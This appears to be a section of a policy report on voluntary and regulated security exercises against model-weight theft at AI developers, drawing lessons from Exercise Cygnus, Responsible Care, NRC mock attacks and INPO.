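Britain's government had more time than Louisiana's to correct the faults an exercise had exposed. In October 2016 it rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise produced 22 lessons and the conclusion that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for such an event. Covid-19 arrived more than three years later, and 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024).

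By January 2020, officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some of the planning for large numbers of deaths. They had not finished planning for extra demand on hospitals and social care, or updated the 2011 national pandemic strategy. In Scotland, 8 of the 22 recommendations were incomplete when the pandemic began, including those on fit-testing protective equipment and expanding social care.

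This work had an owner and a deadline, unlike the buses in Louisiana. In March 2017 ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board with a written work plan to be completed by early 2018. But the health department committed too few people, and officials later moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018. The ministerial committee above it could not object because it had last met in February 2017.

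Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him because it meant there was a structure to get the work done. A spreadsheet of corrective actions could easily reassure an executive at an AI company in the same way, even if nobody had opened it for months.

Completing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have fully prepared Britain for Covid-19. The exercise dealt only with influenza and did not test whether the country could stop a virus from spreading, so nobody practised mass testing or lockdowns in it. But the inquiry concluded that the country would have been far better prepared if it had properly acted on its past exercises. Exercises since 2003 had repeatedly exposed several of the same weaknesses.

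At an AI developer, a model launch could divert staff from repairs, as Brexit did. The company can guard against this by setting aside money and staff time for repairs before the exercise. It can also prevent the action's owner from extending the deadline, and automatically refer every serious fault more than 30 days overdue to the board. The planner of the next exercise should start from the list of open faults, and a repeated fault should count as more serious than a new one.

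### What to publish

Secrecy kept the lessons of Cygnus from people who needed them. The Local Government Association, whose members run much of England's social care, got the report only in 2020, after another body had gone to court. Care home companies and the Royal College of Nursing could not learn from it either. An AI developer would be doing the same if it discovered that its cloud provider's night desk couldn't disconnect a server but didn't tell the provider.

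The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, and within six months an action plan that names who will take each step, except where national security prevents it. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* says the government agreed to aim for three months on its largest exercises but warned that a report could take up to 12 months.

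Its next big exercise, another pandemic rehearsal called Exercise Pegasus, has taken longer. The three main days were in September and October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* commits the government to publishing the full report in winter 2026. The wait is partly due to a final phase on recovery, which the government planned for summer 2026. Interim findings had already gone into the draft strategy, according to a minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*.

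A developer has roughly three choices about disclosure.

| | What outsiders learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full critique | What failed and why | Thieves can use any fault that is still open |
| Summary with counts | Whether the company repairs its faults on time | The company decides what counts as one fault |
| Confidential report to the board or a government | Nothing directly | No outside pressure if the recipients do nothing |

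It is probably best to give the board the full critique and the public a summary that would be of little help to a thief. In the summary, the company might report that it held one unannounced exercise in March, failed it, and found nine faults, three of them serious. It might add that by September it had closed six after a retest, two were still open, and a third was 40 days overdue.

Counts of corrected faults are easy to manipulate. A company could split one trivial fault into five, close them all and report that it had dealt with most of its problems. The summary should therefore count serious faults separately and give the age of the oldest one still open.

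The UK Government (2025) published a dated update on each of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations, with one marked as closed, and in 2026 it said it would track progress on a later set in a dashboard. Readers can compare these updates with the original wording in the inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*. A developer could go further and have its evaluator confirm the published counts, so that readers don't have to rely on the company's own account of which faults it has repaired.

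Confidential reporting lets staff be specific, but a board can still be falsely reassured, as Hancock was. The board should receive the list of overdue faults with the name of each owner, and should question the owners itself. A government agency could also warn other developers about a common fault, if the company allows it to share the finding.

### Critiques in court

A company's lawyers may prefer that nobody writes a critique, because a plaintiff could obtain it after a real theft. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a court could still see the log that records the order at 3:50.

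Seeking this protection could also keep faults from being corrected. Lawyers might limit who inside the company may read the critique, or ask the evaluator to leave out recommendations. After the Sunday exercise, the head of infrastructure could then receive an order to change a policy without an explanation of what had gone wrong. A critique of an exercise is also less likely to qualify for protection than a report on a real breach, because the company would write it whether or not it expected a lawsuit.

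It makes more sense for the lawyers to give their advice on legal risk in a separate, private memo and for the critique to cover only events, causes and corrective actions. The head of infrastructure needs to know only that the engineer had no authority to block the transfer. Calling the policy "reckless" would add no useful information, and a plaintiff could quote it.

Repairing a fault doesn't remove all the legal risk. US federal courts generally do not accept a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence, but this rule does not cover repairs made before the injury, as those prompted by an exercise would be. The most damaging document would probably be a list showing that a serious fault was months overdue for repair when a thief exploited it. If the company decides not to repair a fault, it should record who accepted the risk and why.

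Legislators could reduce the fear of lawsuits by giving the critique legal protection. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from civil suits for damages, so the board can state a probable cause without deciding who pays. No comparable protection exists for AI developers' security exercises.

The company can describe each fault in public once the repair has passed its retest, because the danger from attackers has mostly ended by then. If other developers are likely to have the same gap in their on-call rules, the company should warn them privately without waiting for its own repair.

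## What voluntary exercises can and cannot do without a regulator

A frontier AI developer can hire outside attackers, let an evaluator grade its response and retest every repair without any law telling it to. It can also stop whenever it likes. The case against relying on voluntary exercises goes roughly like this:

1. A developer can decline to hold exercises, or drop a promise to hold them.
2. If it does hold one, it can choose an easy scenario and a convenient date.
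3. If the exercise goes badly, it can keep the result to itself.
4. It can put off repairs that cost money or delay a product.
5. A developer that does everything properly bears costs that its rivals avoid, so sooner or later it will stop.

On this view, voluntary exercises will do little to prevent a theft of model weights, and may do harm by persuading the public that developers are prepared. Companies are free to behave this way, but the argument fails if few of them do. There is already some evidence about AI developers declining exercises. OpenAI removed safety drills from its framework, and Anthropic's policy no longer lists its commitment to exercises. For the other behavior the argument predicts, the best evidence comes from older industries.

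### Responsible Care and its missing inspectors

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main American chemical trade association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

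The programme demanded very little, according to King and Lenox's 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

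King and Lenox compared the toxicity-weighted emissions of chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Once the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in the same period, so a member could have truthfully advertised great progress even if the programme had contributed nothing.

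A larger study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a similar result. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using a method meant to separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that join and those that don't. In a summary of this work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that members did not cut their pollution compared with equivalent non-members.

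The same two researchers also studied industrial accidents, where the programme does seem to have helped. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the cost of accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The results probably differ because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear the harm from its pollution. A theft of model weights would harm the developer, because the weights are a valuable asset, and would also harm other people if the thief misused them. The developer therefore has a good reason to rehearse stopping the transfer, but a weaker one to rehearse what it would tell a government after a theft.

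The association eventually added inspections. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and a mandatory security programme that third parties verify. Nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo outside audits, according to American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024). The pollution studies end before these changes, so they are evidence only against voluntary programmes that nobody checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King mentions a federal report that credits the research with helping to improve Responsible Care. If so, publishing the members' poor record did more to change the programme than ten years of self-assessment had.

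Researchers could embarrass the industry only because US law already required chemical plants to report their emissions. Nobody could do the same study of AI developers' exercises, because there is no public record of which developers held them or how they went.

### The NRC's mock attacks of the 1990s

The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, ran mock attacks on them from 1991 to 2001, about once every eight years at each site. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), an audit for Congress, found that every operator had agreed to take part although no law, regulation or order required the exercises. Companies will therefore sometimes accept exercises they are free to refuse. However, these companies needed the NRC's permission to run their plants, and no AI developer depends on a regulator in that way.

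The NRC gave operators up to 12 months' notice so that they could arrange a second team of guards to protect the plant during the exercise. Many took advantage of this to add guards, fences and defensive positions, or to give the defenders extra training. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 exercises, plants used more guards than their security plans required, by an average of 80 percent. Operators could send the extra guards home afterwards, and the NRC could not object because the plans had never included them.

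GAO read the reports on all 80 exercises and sorted them by whether they mentioned such preparations.

| Defences on the day | Exercises | Attackers won at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than in the security plan | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| All | 80 | 29 | 36% |

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide. If all 80 defences had failed at the rate of the unprepared ones, the attackers would have won about 43 times instead of 29, so the preparations may have hidden some 14 failures. The estimate is rough because operators chose whether to prepare. The reports also left out many of the extra guards, so some of the plants in the second row had probably prepared too.

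The attackers were also weak, mostly off-duty guards and managers with no training in terrorist tactics, and some stood to benefit from losing. Most carried rubber guns, so controllers had to guess who had shot whom. The NRC never tested the plants against the full threat that its own rules required them to withstand.

Critics report a higher failure rate than GAO does. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, counts 27 failures at the first 57 plants, or 47 percent. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter nuclear security. David Orrik, who led the exercises, gave Congress a similar figure, 46 percent, which the watchdog group POGO quoted in its own testimony. The NRC objected that the exercises were not pass-or-fail tests and that operators immediately corrected or compensated for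 each weakness. Even by GAO's lower count, more than a third of the defences failed, although the plants had known for months that the exercises were coming.

The operators' own reports were much more favorable. Each plant sent the NRC a security self-assessment every quarter, and none of the 104 plants identified a problem in 2001, 2002 or the first half of 2003. Yet NRC inspectors recorded 72 security violations in 2000 and 2001. They found one guard asleep on duty for more than half an hour, and another who had falsified a log to show patrols of an area that had no other protection. The operators had to report only the most serious problems, which partly explains why they reported none. Still, an AI developer that reports no security problems for two and a half years deserves some suspicion.

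By Lyman's account, the industry was embarrassed by poor results and pressed the NRC to cancel the exercises, which it did in the summer of 1998. Orrik filed a formal dissent, and colleagues who shared these concerns went to the press. That November the NRC (1998) announced that its chairman had reinstated the exercises, starting with the 11 sites that had never had one.

The industry then proposed that operators run the exercises themselves while the NRC watched. Orrik called this a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping" of whatever the industry thought it could afford. In July 2001 the NRC (2001) announced a one-year pilot of self-testing at eight volunteer plants, some of which might then be exempt from the NRC's own exercises. The plan's one clear advantage was that full exercises would take place every three years instead of every eight.

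The attacks of September 11, 2001, made any weakening of security unpopular, and in 2005 Congress required the NRC to conduct the exercises itself, every three years. Lyman estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of plants now fail in a given year. That low rate can't be attributed to the law alone, because the NRC also made plants add guards and barriers after 2001.

### Why peer grades carry weight in nuclear power

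The nuclear industry also built a voluntary body that many people regard as a success, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Utilities set it up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and fund it. INPO sends teams to each plant and grades it from 1 (the best) to 4, but doesn't publish the grades.

A poor grade can still hurt a utility, because the people who run the other utilities sit on INPO's board. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities among the directors. They have a reason to care how safely other plants are run. According to Devanney, a blogger who prefers INPO to the NRC, they realised after Three Mile Island that federal law in effect made the plants one another's insurers. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO can also involve the NRC. King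 and Lenox report that it has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested this arrangement in the 1980s. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), records that INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984. A year later the decline had continued, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's chairman that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low", according to another TMIA chronology.

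INPO noticed the problem early, perhaps before the government did. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC charged no violation. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors. The problems continued despite the fine and INPO's warning letter. On March 31, 1987, more than two years after that letter, the NRC shut the plant down because control room operators had repeatedly slept on duty (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). The NRC's chairman later also blamed the company's management for failing to correct the operators.

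Peer pressure became more effective once the plant was closed. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the company about its "serious performance problems". The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. Five days later Austin resigned, after INPO called Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and the nation in a report. By then the shutdown had cost the company $58 million, according to TMIA. Later that year the NRC (1988) confirmed that it had imposed its largest fine ever on a utility.

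The case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant supports the worry about delayed repairs, because the plant's operator ignored accurate private criticism for two years. It also suggests that secrecy is less of a problem than the critics think if someone who can act sees the results. When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sent its letter in 1988, the company was losing money every day and needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent to reopen the plant.

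After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman Bill Reilly said this would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of the commission's final report, called for more effective government oversight but considered the industry's own commitment even more important. The commission also saw difficulties in transferring the model. American reactors stood on only 66 sites and belonged to 26 utilities, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* recounts, so their owners could monitor one another.

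There are even fewer frontier AI developers, which should make peer review easier. But they compete fiercely, whereas regulation shielded many utilities from competition. AI developers also don't pay for each other's accidents, and they have no equivalent of the NRC. Even NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, credits the industry's improved performance partly to "a strong independent nuclear regulator" in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

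### What voluntary exercises do well

A developer can hold its first voluntary exercise next month, without waiting for a legislature to pass a law and an agency to hire staff and write rules. By the time a regulator could require an exercise, the developer might have replaced its models, its network and half its security team.

Companies also know their own systems. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official who defends giving plant operators a larger role, told Nuclear News that operators know their facilities better than the agency does and can make scenarios more realistic (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). AI companies probably have an even greater advantage over the government, because few government employees have worked on a large training cluster. An official who didn't know that a server held weights would leave it out of the scenario.

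Candour is a less certain advantage of voluntary exercises. Groom argues that people learn more when nobody declares a winner, and INPO's confidential visits seem to produce frank criticism from the visitors. But when plants reported on themselves, also without much fear of punishment, they found nothing wrong. A voluntary exercise is likely to be candid if outsiders judge it and the company's managers can't edit what the outsiders write.

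Voluntary practice can also shape later laws. The European Union's rules for testing banks, for example, grew out of TIBER-EU, a voluntary framework. The 2005 law used the same three-year interval as the NRC's self-testing pilot, although Congress rejected self-testing itself. An AI developer that keeps good records now could show legislators how long an exercise takes, what it disrupts and which criteria work.

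Security exercises help a company whether or not its rivals run them, so the claim that honest companies will give up when their rivals don't take part seems weak for the exercises themselves. It is stronger for publishing the results, because a developer that announces a failed exercise looks worse than a competitor that says nothing, even if the competitor would have done worse. Developers may therefore keep running exercises voluntarily but stop publishing the results.

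### When the regulator weakens the test

A regulator can do most of what critics fear companies will do. The NRC cancelled its mock attacks when the results were embarrassing. Its inspectors classed all 72 security violations of 2000 and 2001 in a category that required no written reply and no routine check that the problem had been fixed. The NRC then rated the plant with the sleeping guard as meeting its security objectives. It had no central system for collecting security findings, so one plant might never hear about a fault found at another.

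The nuclear industry has also influenced how strong an attack the NRC requires plants to withstand. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian complained that companies had two opportunities to lobby the NRC while it was deciding on that standard.

In 2026 the NRC returned to something like the proposal of 2001. According to NRC background material, NEI had asked the agency in July 2025 to stop leading the exercises. The NRC's staff wanted a smaller change. Their paper to the commissioners, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), proposed that operators could write the detailed scenarios, subject to the NRC's approval, and that the NRC would still run the exercises. The NRC would stop using the words "effective" and "ineffective" in the results, and would no longer count losing to the attackers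 as a violation in itself. The paper also warned that people might see a conflict of interest in letting operators help design their own tests.

The commissioners went further. In the memo *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the Commission's secretary told staff that after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC would move to observing a single exercise run by the operator and move away from supplying the laser equipment and mock attackers. Together with other cuts, these changes halve the resources for security inspections, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes.

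Supporters can point to two decades of improvement at the plants. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that inspections will keep their basic goals and concentrate on what matters most. Groom adds that the NRC will still choose the target inside the plant. But the staff's background material reports that exercises still expose weaknesses that inspectors can't easily see in written plans, even at plants that have been through many exercises, which is a good argument for the other side.

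Lyman considers the change legally dubious. Under the 2005 law, the Commission "shall conduct" the evaluations and must mitigate conflicts of interest, and a court might have to decide whether watching an operator's exercise satisfies the law. A law on AI exercises should specify who runs them, because requiring them at a fixed interval doesn't settle that.

A regulator is still useful despite these failures. The staff's dissent, the leaks, GAO's audit and the 2005 law all pushed the NRC back towards stricter tests, and each depended on the agency having public duties and keeping records. Outsiders are much less likely to find out if a private company quietly stops its exercises.

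### Who else could impose a consequence

Until a regulator exists, other people could make it costly for a developer to skip an exercise or ignore the result.

| Substitute | Who could act | What they could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance terms | Insurer | Raise the price, exclude theft from cover or refuse the policy | Few known thefts on which to base a price |
| Government contracts | Agency that buys the model | Withhold payment, end the contract or not renew it | The agency may need the model too much to enforce the terms |
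| Customer requirements | Large business customer | Take its business elsewhere | The customer's service may continue as normal after a theft |
| Board duties | Directors, and shareholders in court | Dismiss executives, cut bonuses or sue directors | Directors may depend on the executives for information |
| Agreement between developers | The other members, or a trustee they appoint | Expel the company or keep its deposit | Competition law, and reluctance to punish a peer |
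| Publication | Customers, staff, journalists and prosecutors | Leave, criticise, or sue over false claims | A silent company avoids most of this |

Government contracts come closest to a regulator's authority. A contract could let the agency choose the week of an exercise, send an evaluator and read the logs, and could require that the fix for any serious fault pass a retest within 90 days. A developer would accept these terms if it wanted the business enough. The contract should cover the developer's main systems for storing weights, since the developer could otherwise guard the government's copy well and neglect the others.

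Insurers want to avoid payouts, so they could ask for the grade of a developer's last exercise. The oil spill commission considered passing evaluations of drilling projects to insurers as well as to regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). But a policy that covers only the developer's own loss gives the insurer no reason to care what a thief does with the model. Insurance would work better if developers were legally liable for harm that follows from a theft, but a legislature or the courts would have to impose that liability.

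A customer such as a hospital would notice an outage at once but might never be affected by a theft from the developer, so its contract is more likely to demand uninterrupted service than protection against theft. That demand could even discourage the developer's staff from disconnecting a server when they should.

A board can act fastest because it can dismiss an executive without anyone's permission. In the United States, shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings about a serious risk, though they seldom win. A written report that the company failed the same critical criterion twice would make such a suit easier, so directors who know this have a reason to demand a fix, but also a reason not to commission the report.

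An agreement between developers would need firmer enforcement than the chemical industry's self-regulation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three dangers for such agreements. Poor performers join to look respectable, members do less than they promised because nobody can see, and companies outside benefit from the industry's better reputation without joining. Each developer could pay a large deposit to an independent trustee and lose it if the evaluator reports that it skipped an exercise or left a serious fault open past its deadline. Developers would then not have to vote on whether to punish their rivals. Lawyers should still check the terms, since King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its members.

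Publication supports all the other substitutes for a regulator, because insurers, customers and shareholders can't respond to a failure they never hear about. It works best when every company reports the same facts in the same form. In California, a promise in a published framework also has some legal force.

None of these people has leverage over every developer. A company that sells mainly to consumers, insures itself and has a controlling shareholder could ignore nearly all of them.

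### The powers a regulator would need

The regulator should set the date of the exercise. Nuclear operators given a year's notice added guards, and an AI developer could prepare in similar ways. The developer should be able to ask for a delay because of a real incident or a danger to customers, but not because of a product launch.

A regulator would also need the right to enter an AI company's buildings and, more importantly, its networks. Testers who break into a computer system without permission may be committing a crime, so the law has to authorise them. The right should extend to cloud providers and to contractors such as Irregular, because a developer's models often run on someone else's machines.

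The developer can help write the scenario, since it knows its systems best. The regulator should choose the target, the strength of the attacker and the speed of the copying, and should make the final decision on everything else. Otherwise, the developer could have the attacker copy slowly enough to be caught.

Access to the logs matters most after the exercise. The regulator needs the original records before the company writes its critique, the power to make the company keep them, and staff who can read them. An official who can't tell a backup from a theft in a network log has to rely on the developer's explanation, much as the NRC relied on quarterly reports that listed no problems.

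Finally, the regulator must be able to order repairs, set a deadline and demand extra protection in the meantime. The US Department of Energy lets its own nuclear sites strengthen their defences before a mock attack, but the improvements then become part of the site's permanent security plan, and inspectors return to check that they are still there. A similar rule for AI developers would help. A developer that turned on a stricter limit on outgoing data the week before an exercise would have to leave it on.

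An order also needs a penalty large enough to outweigh the developer's incentive to launch a product on schedule. Peach Bottom's owner tolerated a $200,000 fine but not the closure of its plant. For an AI developer, the equivalent of closure might be a ban on storing new models on the faulty system until the repair passes a retest. That would delay the next release without cutting off users of the current one.
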